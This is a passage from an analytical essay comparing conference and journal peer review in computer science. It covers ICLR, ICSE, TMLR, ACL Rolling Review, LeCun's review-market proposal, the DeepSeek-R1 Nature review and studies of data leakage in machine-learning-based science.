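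This is much harder at ICLR, where the average reviewer for 2026 wrote about four reviews, whereas committee members at programming-language conferences usually read 15 to 30 papers, according to McKinley. An area chair at a large AI conference sees more papers than a reviewer but may know nothing about the people who reviewed them. In a discussion published by AIhub, a website about AI research, one researcher complained of seeing only "reviewer number 25567" and having no idea how far to trust that person's judgement.

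Eeckhout proposed to preserve the meeting by having a large review committee write most of the reviews and a small program committee meet to decide. For 800 submissions, the plan would require 400 reviewers and a program committee of 53, which would discuss about 180 papers over two days, partly in parallel sessions. With the same proportions, ICLR's 19,525 submissions would need a program committee of about 1,300 people and a meeting of some 50 days. Large conferences can still compare papers within small groups, but no committee can apply one standard to all the papers by discussing them together.

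### An audience that can answer back

Barak finds that a talk conveys the main ideas of a theory paper better than the paper does, and thinks that computer scientists give better talks than researchers in many journal-based fields because so much depends on them. Ernst also values the hallway conversations afterwards. The National Research Council reported that audience comments often had a direct and immediate effect on a project.

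In 1994, though, a typical talk lasted 20 to 30 minutes. *A Retrospective on ICSE 2022* (2022) describes sessions of about six to ten five-minute talks, with time for questions. MSR, a conference on mining software repositories held alongside ICSE, gave research papers ten minutes in its 2026 programme. Five minutes is long enough to advertise a paper, but hardly long enough for listeners to find a flaw in its method. Large machine-learning conferences present most of their papers as posters, which allow longer questioning by fewer people.

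The audience also hears a paper too late to affect the decision to accept it. Final versions of papers accepted for ICSE 2027 are due no later than late January, and the conference begins on 25 April. Good questions may improve the team's next study, but they won't change the published paper. A conference can give papers an audience without selecting them itself, since journal-first authors speak at ICSE too.

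### Newcomers as judges and authors

Conference committees change every year and often include postdocs and junior faculty, while journal boards are more senior and stable. Barak worries that a stable board can keep out excellent work that doesn't appeal to its members. In a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, two groups of reviewers often disagreed about the same papers, and Barak saw even this disagreement as a reason to rotate the people in charge.

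McKinley makes the same case in more detail. Journal editors typically serve three to six years and make all the final decisions. On most conference committees in programming languages, 10 to 30 percent of members have recently finished a doctorate, and they learn to judge research by arguing with senior colleagues. Very large conferences draw on even more new reviewers, but an anonymous online discussion offers much less of this training. McKinley also credits conferences with reviewing every submission, but ICLR now desk-rejects hundreds.

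New authors get into software-engineering conferences in large numbers. Alchokr, Krüger and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Newcomers' Contributions to Software-Engineering Conferences*, examined 4,620 papers from ICSE, FSE and ASE up to 2020. They defined newcomers as authors with no previous main-track paper at that conference. The newcomers' share fell as the conferences aged but never dropped below half.

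After ICSE began hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2018, newcomers made up 68.9 percent of its authors over the next three years, up from 63.6 percent over the previous three. After the same reform, the share barely changed at ASE and fell slightly at FSE. Hiding names may have helped newcomers at ICSE, though other changes could explain the rise.

None of this shows that conferences are more open than journals. The researchers had no data on rejected papers and did not study journals. The newcomers they counted could include established professors publishing at ICSE for the first time, or students with well-known co-authors. Journals can also hide authors' names from reviewers.

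### Papers about things people build

The 1999 memo also argues that conferences suit computer science research. It quotes Fred Brooks, of the University of North Carolina, who observed that a new fact about nature is a contribution however small, but anyone can build something new, so researchers who build things must show that their creation is better. Much of the evidence is in the artifact, which other people can run and measure, so the paper can be short. Theorists have no such artifact, and the memo notes their long tradition of completing conference papers for journals.

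*Research Evaluation For Computer Science* (Bertrand Meyer and colleagues, Communications of the ACM, 2009) illustrates the point with Google's early search engine. A paper explained PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links to them, but only the working site could show that the method worked at the scale of the web.

This is a good argument for sharing artifacts, but journal articles can come with them too. Experiments often need more space, and Ernst recommends journals to authors with too many experimental results for a conference paper. A short paper is also a poor substitute for a longer one if the artifact does not work. Ernst counts the demand for novelty as a strength of conferences, but *On the Abolition of the “ICSE Paper”* (2026) quotes software-engineering researchers who blame that demand for prototypes that are painful to set up and work mainly on "toy examples". It proposes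 replacing the traditional ICSE paper with two new types, a registered proposal and a results report.

### What defenders concede and how they would repair it

Ernst accepts that journal reviews may be more thorough. A journal reviewer should ideally spend days on a paper, while a conference reviewer has too many papers to do that and may accept an author's proof without checking it. The National Research Council thought reviewing at the most selective conferences was often as thorough as at journals, but warned that at large ones it "cannot be as carefully done". This weakens the 1999 memo's claim that four or five reviews give a more complete assessment than two or three, since several quick readings can all miss the same error.

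McKinley proposes adding outside committees of specialists, letting authors answer the reviews, and removing page limits from the final version. Page limits on submissions protect reviewers' time, but there is little reason to shorten a paper that people will read online. The Computing Research Association's *CRA Best Practice Memos* describes another remedy, dating from 2015: judging researchers by the quality of their work rather than the number of their papers.

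The council considered the lack of a second review the main weakness of conference selection. About half the papers in two ACM journals had needed a second review. Some conferences had begun to use shepherding, in which a committee member works with a promising paper's authors and checks the revised version. ICSE's major revisions go further, because the paper returns to all its reviewers. Most of the papers accepted for 2026 went through a major revision, so ICSE has largely answered the council's objection, although ICLR and NeurIPS have not.

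Barak thinks conferences are better at picking out papers of broad interest, and journals are better at verifying that a paper is correct and complete. Barak therefore favours an "integrated" model, in which a journal would automatically take papers from certain conferences and begin at the revision stage. Its referees could then concentrate on checking the work instead of judging its importance again. TSE, TOSEM and ICSE have started a more modest scheme to reduce the effort of reviewing journal extensions of conference papers. Informatics Europe (2024), an association of computing departments, describes models that publish conference papers directly in a journal as a growing practice.

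Barak's plan relies only on the claim that conferences are good at selection, which is easier to defend than the claim that they are superior in everything that matters. The plan also depends on authors completing the journal stage, which many stopped doing once a conference paper was enough to build a career.

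## The case for journals as the place where claims are checked

Barak would have conferences select the important papers and have journals verify them afterwards. Other computer scientists would leave both jobs to journals, so that conferences could go back to being meetings.

In *Time for Computer Science to Grow Up* (2009), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow argued that journals should be the place where claims are checked. He wrote that conferences can rate papers and researchers, spread new results, help people network and recruit, and give a community a place to argue, but that in computing, rating had become their main job and was getting in the way of the others. He wanted the leading conferences to meet less often, accept every reasonable paper and stop publishing proceedings. Online archives would spread new results, and universities would hire and promote people mainly on their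 journal articles.

Halpern and Parkes (2011) argued in *Journals for Certification, Conferences for Rapid Dissemination* that once every paper sits in the same free archive, authors need a way to make theirs stand out, and that careful journal review is the best one available. They used "journal" to mean only an editor-in-chief and a board whose judgement the community respects, with or without a publisher. In their view, citation counts could not replace journal review, because they follow fads, vary between fields and cannot establish that a result is correct. They conceded that journal review is a flawed form of certification but considered it better than the alternatives.

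They also worried about researchers who work between fields. Some leading biology journals refused papers that had already appeared at computational-biology conferences, so researchers who published at a conference, as computer scientists expect, could be unable to publish the journal article that biologists would recognise.

### How journal review should catch errors

Lior Shamir's *The effect of conference proceedings on the scholarly communication in Computer Science* compares the two review procedures. Conference reviewers typically have three to eight weeks to read a stack of papers. A report is useless if it arrives after the committee has met, so a reviewer who finds a suspicious step in a proof may not have time to work through it. A journal editor can usually give that reviewer longer. The editor can also look for the best people to judge each paper, whereas a conference chair has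 to rely on a fixed pool of reviewers who may know the field but not the exact topic.

Shamir argued that because conference reviewers never see a corrected version, they accept marginal papers that nobody quite wanted to reject and turn down strong papers with weaknesses that their authors could easily have explained. He thought rebuttals rarely led to major improvements. Halpern and Parkes added that journals have room for full proofs and additional experiments, and that conference reviewers seldom check proofs as thoroughly as journal reviewers do.

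For the imagined paper on a coding agent, an editor could recruit one reviewer who knows how collections of bug reports go wrong and another who knows how language models memorise code. The second reviewer might ask for a list of every bug whose fix was public when the model's training ended. The editor can wait for the list, the article has room for it, and the same reviewer can check it before the editor accepts the paper.

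ICSE already allows major revisions, which addresses Shamir's complaint about corrected versions. ICLR and NeurIPS have no equivalent, so the argument for journals is stronger against machine-learning conferences than against ICSE.

Neither Fortnow nor Shamir had much direct evidence that journals find more errors. Fortnow asserted that two or three careful journal reports are more detailed than four or five rushed ones. Shamir cited an experiment in which a second, "shadow" committee picked only 11 of the 27 papers that a conference had accepted, but the experiment didn't test whether journal reviewers would agree more often. He also used citation data from CiteSeerX, an index of computing papers. Conferences made up 88 of its 100 most influential publication venues, yet only 22 of its 100 most cited works were conference papers. The most useful work may end up in journals, but a citation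 doesn't mean that anyone checked the result.

Shamir's most memorable example is from 2005, when the WMSCI conference accepted a paper of meaningless text that MIT students had generated by computer. The students suspected that some organisers would accept any paper to collect the registration fee. Shamir conceded that the case was not representative, and it has little bearing on conferences that reject three quarters of their submissions.

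### The harm attributed to conferences

Fortnow thought the conference system also made the research worse. Authors submit when a deadline comes up rather than when the work is ready, and many do just enough work to be accepted, producing what he called "least-publishable units". Committees settle the hard cases by consensus, which he believed favours technical advances in established areas over new directions. The top theory conferences had initially rejected, or never published, nearly half of the papers that won the Gödel Prize, an award for the best work in theoretical computer science.

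The prize is weaker evidence for journals than it looks, because only papers that had already appeared in a journal could win it. Fortnow did not say how many of the winners a journal had first rejected, and some may never have been submitted to a top conference.

It is also hard to tell how much authors split up their work. Shamir counted 1,857 papers at the three most prestigious computer-vision conferences of 2009 and doubted that the subject had made that much progress in a year, but a growing field would produce more papers even if nobody split their work. If universities counted journal articles instead, as Fortnow wanted, authors would have the same reason to divide a study into several articles. Deadline pressure is more specific to conferences, since authors can submit to a journal on any day of the year.

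Selective reviewing also harms conferences as meetings. Conferences that wanted to stay small and selective turned away good papers, and researchers founded new conferences to take them. Fortnow counted about a dozen in theoretical computer science in the United States alone. Few people had the time or money to attend one without a paper to present, so each drew only a fraction of the community. Shamir pointed out that a committee choosing papers also chooses whom attendees can meet. Students who could have brought a poster to a large biomedical meeting have to compete with established researchers for a place at these conferences, which have little room for unfinished or speculative work.

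Shamir did see one advantage in the computing system: researchers can present their newest results safely, because the conference paper itself gives them the credit. Many life scientists leave such results out of their talks for fear that somebody else will publish the journal article first. Abolishing proceedings could therefore make computing talks less interesting, unless authors were confident that a preprint would protect their claim.

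Fortnow's description of many small, exclusive meetings no longer fits machine learning, which has three huge conferences. But ICLR, at least, still reviews papers mainly to select them, which Fortnow wanted conferences to stop doing.

### Could journals be fast enough?

In a May 2009 editorial, Moshe Vardi asked whether the conference system was worth fixing. Ten months later, in *Revisiting the Publication Culture in Computing Research*, he reported that most of the reaction to his and Fortnow's articles had been sympathetic. One reader, Jano van Hemert, objected that computing's journals would have to mature first. He wrote that most of them took at least a year to decide on a paper, while editors in other fields took weeks or even days.

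Vardi had seen no data comparing the fields but accepted that computing's journals were slow. Part of the delay came after acceptance, because a successful print journal could have up to two years' worth of articles waiting. Electronic publishing could remove most of that delay. He blamed the rest on computer scientists, who edit and referee the journals but gave this work less attention than conference committee work because they took journals less seriously.

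If Vardi was right, journals are slow partly because conferences matter more, and journals might speed up if that changed. Software-engineering reviewers are reluctant to take on journal papers, which fits this explanation, but they could also prefer a fixed workload.

Halpern and Parkes agreed that journals would have to become much faster. They suggested having the same reviewers read a conference paper and its extended journal version, and having journals pass on their reviews when they reject a paper, as Halpern had done when he edited the Journal of the ACM. They also liked an economics journal's rule that authors either pay $350 to submit or promise two prompt reviews, with a $200 penalty for lateness.

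Database research already had a working example. Anyone who wanted to present at the VLDB conference had to submit to its journal, which took papers all year, guaranteed reviews within two months and allowed revisions. A journal can evidently work at close to a conference's speed, but VLDB's kept tight page limits, so it lacked the extra length that is supposed to be one of a journal's advantages.

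### What journal review added to the DeepSeek-R1 paper

The paper on R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a recent example of what journal review can do for research on an AI system. The company trained R1 to solve mathematics and programming problems largely by trial and error, rewarding it for correct final answers. DeepSeek posted a preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), on 22 January 2025. Nature published a reviewed version on 17 September, along with documents from the review.

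Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* described R1 as probably the first major large language model to go through peer review. The table combines the article's account of what was new with critics' remaining objections.

| Subject | New or changed by September 2025 | Still missing or in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | More detail on the kinds of data | The data themselves, their exact sources and how DeepSeek collected them |
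| Copying from rivals | A statement to the referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models | How much AI-written text from the web the underlying model had absorbed |
| Cost | A figure of $294,000 for training R1, on top of about $6 million for the underlying model | Claims of cost-efficiency, which a later critique questioned |
| Safety | More detail on safety | Tests against users who actively try to defeat the safeguards |
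| Description of reasoning | Less wording that made the model sound human | Whether the "thoughts" it writes out reflect how it reaches an answer |

According to Scientific American, DeepSeek responded to the referees by toning down the human-sounding language and clarifying technical details, including those about data and safety. The cost figure was also new, though a referee may not have asked for it.

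The largest remaining gap was information about the training data. In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a researcher who published a critique of the article complains that the main text says only that the data came from the internet. The 83-page supplement lists how many mathematics problems and how much code DeepSeek used, but not where they came from or whether they posed bias or copyright problems. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* scored the company zero for disclosing how it acquires its data.

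One of the referees evidently found the paper worth publishing without accepting all of its interpretation. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University told Science News, for *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, that the company had "basically showed its hand" by submitting to review. DeepSeek's researchers took the growing use of words such as "wait" in the model's output as a sign of self-reflection, but Kambhampati was not persuaded. The training had rewarded everything the model wrote on the way to a correct answer, including dead ends, so he thought the rewards could show little about whether the model had learned a sound process. He also doubted that a fixed set of test problems can distinguish reasoning from memorised answers.

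The review did more to inform readers about R1 than to establish that the claims were true. Lewis Tunstall, another referee, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure about the accusation of copying. He found DeepSeek's account plausible because other laboratories had tried to replicate the method and found that it worked well without such copying. They could start replicating it as soon as the preprint appeared, months before Nature published the paper.

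Some of these changes could have happened at a conference too. An exchange with referees about copying resembles a rebuttal, and researchers can still tone down the language of a conference paper after it is accepted. A long supplement and revision before the decision are more typical of a journal. This is also only one case, and an unusual one, because a stock-market crash drew the referees' attention, which has happened with few papers in TSE or JMLR.

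### Leakage in journal articles

The best evidence against relying on journals comes from other sciences that have adopted machine learning. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) looked at studies that use a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. For example, a model that predicts hypertension well might show that certain symptoms are early signs of it. To measure performance fairly, researchers train the model on some of their data and test it on the rest.

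Data leakage occurs when the way researchers collect, select or prepare data gives a model clues it would not have in real use. It usually makes the model look better than it is. In one study, the patient data included whether each patient took drugs for hypertension, which made the diagnosis trivial to predict. In another, tissue images from the same patients appeared in both the training data and the test data, although the model was meant to predict mutations in new patients. The imagined coding agent would have the same problem if its language model had been trained on the bug fixes.

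Kapoor and Narayanan relied on articles in which researchers had documented such errors in their own fields. They found 22, covering 17 fields and 294 affected papers. They call the total a lower bound because fields use different names for the same mistakes, which prevented a systematic search, and because most of the reviews they found had examined only the text of papers and not the code.

The preprint of *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) reported more affected papers (329) from fewer reviews (20) than the published version. By May 2024, Princeton University's running list of the same name had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 affected papers. Twenty of those reviews give both the number of papers examined and the number with errors. Across these reviews, 560 of 1,014 papers had errors, or 55 percent. This rate can't be generalized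 to science as a whole, because people are more likely to audit a literature they already distrust, and some papers may appear in more than one review.

#### The civil-war studies

Kapoor and Narayanan reanalysed research on predicting civil wars to see whether such errors change a paper's conclusions. Political scientists had begun to report that complex machine-learning models predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression, an older and simpler statistical method. A search found 124 papers, of which 12 predicted civil war, tested the model on separate data and came with complete code and data.

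Four of the 12 contained leakage, and these were the same four that claimed an advantage for complex models. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, so information from the test cases got into training. Two others reused a dataset with values filled in this way, and the fourth included variables that were stand-ins for civil war itself. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared in three of the papers. In the other, it shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 on a scale where a score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

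They found a second weakness, which could be detected without access to the code. Nine of the 12 papers compared models without a significance test or any estimate of uncertainty. One of the nine had only 11 outbreaks of civil war in its test data. Its model scored 0.85 on the same scale, but the plausible range was 0.66 to 0.95, and the model was not significantly better than its competitors.

All four papers with leakage appeared in top-ten journals of political science or international relations. According to the 2022 preprint, nobody could have caught the errors by reading the papers. If so, a longer deadline or another round of comments would have helped only if a referee had also examined the code. Journals often don't require authors to show referees any code or data, and checking them takes more time than most referees have. An editor who chooses referees for their knowledge of civil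 wars may also choose nobody who knows how machine-learning studies go wrong. A careful reader could have noticed the missing uncertainty estimates, so those are harder to excuse.

This seriously weakens the idea that acceptance by a good journal means someone has checked the result. But it does not show that conferences check better, because Kapoor and Narayanan had no comparison group of conference papers. They also excluded research on machine-learning methods, which is most of what NeurIPS and ICLR publish. They mostly studied scientists using tools from outside their own discipline, who may make more of these mistakes. The running list also covers fields where conferences are important, and reports errors in 11 of 58 papers in software engineering and 22 of 30 in computer security, but it does not record where those papers appeared.

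Kapoor and Narayanan propose that authors fill in a form of 21 questions, explaining, for instance, how they kept the test data separate and why each input is legitimate. In their own test, the form would have exposed the leakage in all four civil-war papers. Authors can still answer wrongly, and nobody can verify the answers without the code and data. A journal has more time to follow up on a doubtful answer, but a conference could require the same form.

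## The case for separating publication from judgement

Halpern and Parkes, who wanted journals to certify research, expected papers to be free online before any journal had judged them. Other computer scientists go further. They regard publishing, checking and presenting a paper as separate jobs, and see no reason for one conference or journal to do all three.

### LeCun's market for reviews

In 2009, four years before the first ICLR, LeCun complained in *A New Publishing Model in Computer Science* that selective conferences favoured small improvements to established methods and delayed original ideas. His main example was SIFT, David Lowe's method for recognising objects in images. Two computer-vision conferences, ICCV and CVPR, rejected early versions in about 1997 and 1998. ICCV accepted a later version in 1999, but only as a poster. A journal published the full version in 2004, and by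 LeCun's account it was the most cited paper in engineering the next year. LeCun thought the delay had set computer vision back by several years. But Lowe had changed the paper between submissions, and one famous case can't show how often reviewers make this mistake.

Under LeCun's proposal, authors would post a paper in an open repository when they thought it was ready, and others could cite it immediately. Anyone could set up a "reviewing entity", which might be a traditional editorial board, an informal group with a common interest or a single researcher. An entity could review any paper without the authors' permission, and several could rate the same paper. Authors could also request a review from one entity at a time, and the entity would have about two weeks to accept or refuse the request. All reviews would be public and citable, whether signed or anonymous. Readers would rate the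 reviews, so careful reviewers could build a reputation to list on their CVs.

LeCun compared this to a stock exchange, with papers as the shares and reviewing entities as the investors. Entities would compete to be the first to recognise a good paper. Nobody would have to review the bad ones, and if an entity refused to review a paper, the authors would lose a little attention but could still publish. The team with the coding agent could post its results on the day it finished. One entity might then specialise in checking whether the test problems had appeared in language models' training data, and another in judging whether an agent is useful to software companies. Readers could choose which of these entities to trust.

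The plan is incompatible with double-anonymous review because the posted papers would carry their authors' names. LeCun called this the main issue. He answered that physicists and mathematicians on arXiv notice good ideas from unknown authors, and that an overlooked paper would at least be available, with a date to prove who had the idea first. But well-known successes by unknown authors don't show how many others went unnoticed.

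### What ICLR adopted

LeCun planned to get researchers to use the system by having a couple of major conferences require it. ICLR did something like this at its first meeting. Its *Publication Model* repeats much of LeCun's text word for word and describes a system that "dissociates dissemination from evaluation". Authors posted their papers on arXiv and sent in the link. The program committee assigned anonymous reviewers, whose reviews went online. Anyone could comment under their own name, and authors could revise as often as they wanted. On a fixed date, the committee chose the talks and posters. Researchers whose papers weren't chosen could submit them elsewhere, but the reviews and comments stayed online.

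ICLR separated publication from judgement, but it had none of the competing reviewing entities LeCun proposed, so a paper's standing still depended largely on one committee's decision.

The team that built OpenReview for the conference recorded how people used it (Soergel, Saunders and McCallum, 2013, *Open Scholarship and Peer Review*). The 67 submissions received 178 reviews, and authors wrote 119 responses. Participants posted 20 comments on papers they had neither written nor reviewed. People with no connection to the conference commented on nine papers, and one of these commenters found an important bug in a proof, which led to a revision.

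Closed review would probably have missed that comment. Still, assigned reviewers did most of the reviewing, and very few comments arrived after the committee announced its decisions. LeCun had predicted that any paper that attracted interest would get a proper review, because researchers with rival methods would want to expose its flaws. They seldom did so on the website, though they may have done so in their own later papers.

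Soergel and colleagues mentioned a possible compromise, in which papers and reviews would be public but the organisers would keep authors' identities secret until the decision. ICLR has since changed its policy on names and now works this way.

Public reviews also let outsiders study the review process. A daily digest from TMLR (2025) describes GenReview, a dataset that covers every ICLR submission from 2018 to 2025 and links each one to its original reviews. Outsiders could not assemble the same data for ICSE or TSE, which keep their reviews private.

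### TMLR: asking only whether the claims hold

ICLR's reviewers still have to judge a paper's importance as well as its correctness. *Future Publication Models @ NIPS* summarises an earlier debate about NeurIPS, in which one participant suggested reviewing papers for correctness alone because novelty and interest are much more subjective. TMLR, which opened in March 2022, comes close to doing this.

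Authors can submit a paper to TMLR on almost any day of the year, usually at conference length. An action editor, whose role resembles an area chair's, obtains three reviews, and the discussion appears on OpenReview. TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria* require that accurate and convincing evidence support the paper's claims, and that some of the journal's readers would be interested in its findings, which the paper must communicate clearly. A reviewer who is unsure whether anyone would be interested should generally assume that someone would. Reviewers must not reject a paper because its method isn't new enough or doesn't beat the best previous result.

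If a paper's claims go beyond its evidence, authors can run more experiments or narrow the claims. If the imagined team can't find out which bug fixes were in its language model's training data, it could claim only that the agent fixed 40 percent of these 500 bugs, and warn that it might do worse on new ones. An ICLR reviewer could reasonably find this too modest to accept. A TMLR reviewer would have to accept it if the evidence supported it and some readers could learn from it. The requirement that some readers could learn from a paper still excludes some correct work, such as a class report that reruns a published experiment without drawing any general lesson.

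TMLR judges importance separately, by awarding "Featured" and "Outstanding" certifications to some of the papers it accepts. *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) counted 908 papers published that year and two new Outstanding certifications. The journal accepted 69 percent of submissions, or 51 percent counting withdrawn and desk-rejected papers. A journal that doesn't select for importance should accept a larger share of papers than NeurIPS does, so the higher rate is weak evidence of how carefully its reviewers check.

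TMLR's median decision on a conference-length paper took 97 days in 2024, compared with 126 at NeurIPS, but its timing is less predictable. TMLR tells authors to expect a decision within about five weeks of the third review. *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?* (Robertson, 2026) found that 82.5 percent of 4,865 decided papers took longer, with a median of 45 days. The rejection rate hardly changed with the length of the wait, and Robertson concluded that the extra time was pure delay. That goes a little too far, because a longer discussion can improve a paper that the editor would have accepted anyway.

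### ACL Rolling Review: reviews that travel with the paper

A team whose paper ICLR rejects has to start again with new reviewers at the next conference. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the leading conferences on language technology, began an experiment called ACL Rolling Review in May 2021 to avoid this waste. A central pool of reviewers serves many conferences and workshops.

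Authors submit a paper to ACL Rolling Review in one of its regular cycles. Reviewers assess it, and an area chair summarizes their reports in a meta-review. Under its rules, the authors can then "commit" the paper and its reviews to a participating conference or workshop, whose program chairs use their own criteria to decide whether to accept it. Authors can instead revise the paper and resubmit it for review. According to ACL, a paper that a conference rejects stays in the system, so its authors can revise it or commit it to another conference.

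This could save a lot of reviewing. If a paper goes to four conferences before one accepts it, its first set of reviews could in principle serve all four. The drawback is that one careless set of reviews can stay with a paper. Authors can resubmit to get different reviewers, but those reviewers may raise new objections. The system also needs many reviewers, and ACL Rolling Review's *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle* (2025) now allows it to call on any qualified author.

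ACL Rolling Review separates reviewing from selection, but it helps readers less than ICLR's system because its reviews are not public. Someone who finds a paper in the proceedings cannot see the reasons reviewers gave program chairs for doubting a result.

### Journal papers at conferences

Acceptance by TMLR does not give authors a chance to present their work in person. Bengio's *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning* suggested that a fast journal should review papers first and conferences should then pick their favourites from those it accepted. Barak proposed the opposite order, with conferences selecting papers before journals checked them.

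Bengio, who co-founded ICLR with LeCun, argued that arXiv now spreads new results better than conferences do, so a conference could highlight work that was a year or two old and only starting to have an influence. Authors would also have a reason to keep polishing a paper instead of submitting it half-finished. Bengio described students who came to him two months before a deadline asking for an idea they could complete in that time.

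Some conferences had already tried parts of this. For its 2013 meeting, the European machine-learning conference ECML PKDD let authors submit all year to either of two journals, one of them *Machine Learning*. Accepted articles also got a presentation slot at the conference, according to ECML PKDD's *New Publication Model*.

Software engineering has made this routine. ICSE's journal-first programme, which dates from 2016, takes papers from TSE, TOSEM and EMSE. Authors send ICSE a two-page proposal that includes the journal's acceptance letter. The organisers check that the paper is eligible but don't review its technical content again. As a rough guide, at least 70 percent of the paper should be new, so the usual journal extension of a conference paper doesn't qualify. Surveys of earlier research don't qualify either. The paper does not appear in ICSE's proceedings.

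If too many authors apply, ICSE gives priority to people who might not otherwise attend and to topics that are scarce elsewhere in the programme. It does not rank the papers by quality, because the journals have already judged them.

NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML have a similar joint track, which had room for up to 150 papers at each conference in 2026. The conferences don't review the papers again, but the track is more selective about TMLR papers. Under ICLR's published rules, any recent JMLR paper is eligible if it does not extend the authors' earlier conference work. A TMLR paper also needs a certification, either one of the two for importance or one for conference presentation, which TMLR announced in October 2025. A sound TMLR paper without one of these is therefore not eligible. TSE's editors consider importance before acceptance, so ICSE has less need for a second filter.

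### Conference papers in journals

Other communities publish their conference papers as a journal issue. By 2011, ACM Transactions on Graphics was publishing every technical paper from SIGGRAPH, the main computer-graphics conference. The International Conference on Logic Programming (ICLP) has published its papers in the journal Theory and Practice of Logic Programming since 2010.

Hermenegildo, who helped design the ICLP arrangement, gives a practical reason for it in *Conferences vs. Journals in CS, what to do?* (2012). The databases that universities use to compare departments cover journals but miss many conferences. At ETH Zurich, a chart of each department's publications made computer science look tiny. Hermenegildo thought computer scientists would struggle to explain their field's customs to every new dean.

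ICLP kept its deadline and its program committee, but its call for papers now invites submissions to a special issue of the journal. At least three referees read each paper, and the committee then accepts it, rejects it or asks for a revision. Revised papers go through a second full round, usually with the same referees. The publisher puts the issue online just before the conference. Printed proceedings used to take two or three months to produce, and dropping them made time for the second round.

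The equivalent in software engineering is Proceedings of the ACM on Software Engineering (PACMSE), a journal that publishes FSE's papers. myhuiban's *Journal Information*, a directory entry, describes PACMSE's model as "built around two rounds of reviewing". ICSE still publishes proceedings, but it also sends papers that need major revisions back to the same reviewers. In judging how well reviewers checked a paper, the second round matters more than whether the paper is called a journal article.

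Halpern and Parkes pointed out in Communications of the ACM that such journal issues keep the conference's page limits and deadlines, which leave little room for serious revision. They also combine publishing, judging and presenting even more closely, so they improve the existing system without following LeCun's principle.

| Scheme | What authors submit | Who judges | By what criterion | What authors get |
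|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | A paper that becomes public before the decision | Assigned reviewers and area chairs; the public can comment | Soundness and value to the field | A place at the conference, or a public rejection with reviews |
| TMLR | Usually a conference-length paper, at almost any time | Three reviewers and an action editor | Evidence for the claims, and interest to some readers | A journal article, sometimes with a certification |
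| ACL Rolling Review | A paper for one of its regular cycles | A central pool, then a conference's program chairs | Each conference sets its own | Reviews that they can take to a conference |
| Journal-first at ICSE | A paper that a partner journal has accepted | The journal; ICSE checks only eligibility | The journal's standards, plus mostly new content | A talk at the conference |
| PACMSE, for FSE | A conference paper | The conference's reviewers, in up to two rounds | The conference's standards | A journal article and a talk |
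| ICSE major revision | A conference paper, then a revised version | The same reviewers both times | ICSE's standards, and whether the changes meet the reviewers' requests | A paper in the proceedings and a talk |

### The journal editors who call reliable filtering a myth

Some software-engineering editors now want to redesign peer review. In a paper for ICSE's 2026 track on the future of the field, Menzies and colleagues reject the idea that peer review reliably filters for quality, which they call the discipline's central myth. They write as if looking back from 2036, so the reforms they describe as accomplished are proposals, and results such as a 40 percent cut in reviewers' reading time are imaginary.

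Proponents of separating publication from judgement base part of their argument on an experiment at NeurIPS in which two committees often disagreed. In software engineering, they found that citations were distributed very unevenly among the researchers who wrote the field's most cited papers from 2013 to 2023, a pattern they associate with chance and the tendency of famous authors to become more famous. They also estimate that only about 500 of 19,000 researchers, or 2.6 percent, belong to this highly cited core, which is far too few to review everyone else's work.

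Neither argument proves much about reviewers. Citations accumulate after publication, so they could be just as uneven if reviewers had chosen every paper perfectly. The data also exclude rejected papers. Highly cited researchers are scarce, but a person can judge a statistical method well without having written a famous paper.

The proposed reforms can be judged separately. The editors propose that their journals share reviews, much as ACL's conferences do, so that authors could no longer hide a rejected paper's history by submitting it to another journal. Software would check whether a submission had the necessary sections and whether its analysis scripts ran, leaving experts to concentrate on the reasoning and methods. Researchers could also publish parts of a study separately, including a registered report containing only the motivation and method. A journal would become more like a digest,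 choosing papers from a common pool to suit its own point of view. This is close to LeCun's idea of a reviewing entity.

The most controversial proposal is a lottery. A small team would quickly score each submission. Papers above a threshold would always get a full review, and the rest would have a chance that rose with their score. The journal could adjust the threshold to match the number of reviewers it had. The lottery is much easier to defend once publication is separate from judgement. Authors who can post preprints would lose only a review, whereas if journals controlled publication, some good papers would go unpublished by chance. Readers would still be unable to tell whether an unreviewed paper was weak or had just lost the lottery.

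### Prestige, audiences and unchecked preprints

One objection to all these schemes is that careers will still depend on the most selective label. LeCun expected that posting a paper would not count on a CV, so his plan also needed respected entities to approve papers. TMLR left importance out of its acceptance decision, then brought it back through certifications, which now determine who can present at the large conferences.

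Submission numbers partly support this objection. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 valid submissions to the main track, of which the conference accepted 24.5 percent. TMLR received about 150 a month in 2024, or roughly 1,800 a year, even though it accepted about half and typically decided sooner. Prestige probably explains much of the difference, but NeurIPS also offers a meeting, and TMLR was then less than three years old. TMLR published 908 papers in 2024, up from 550 in 2023, so a fair number of authors value its less selective label.

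Formal recognition can matter as much as prestige. Cho and colleagues reported that several authors had asked for TMLR to be listed in databases such as Scopus, because some institutions seem to count only journals listed there. Scopus approved the journal in January 2025.

Another objection is that nobody reads journal papers unless their authors present them. ICLR (2023) hoped to draw more attention to certified TMLR papers when it first invited their authors to its 2024 meeting. For 2025, ICLR planned to invite about 100 TMLR papers from the previous two years, and the final selection was 75. TMLR published more than 1,400 papers in 2023 and 2024.

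NeurIPS (2025) listed 34 papers in the journal track of its 2025 meeting, 14 from JMLR and 20 from the Annals of Statistics, compared with 5,290 in the main track. The 88 journal papers scheduled for 2026 are still well under the joint track's limit of 150, so lack of space can't explain the low number. The certification requirement may have kept it down, or authors may not have thought the trip worthwhile.

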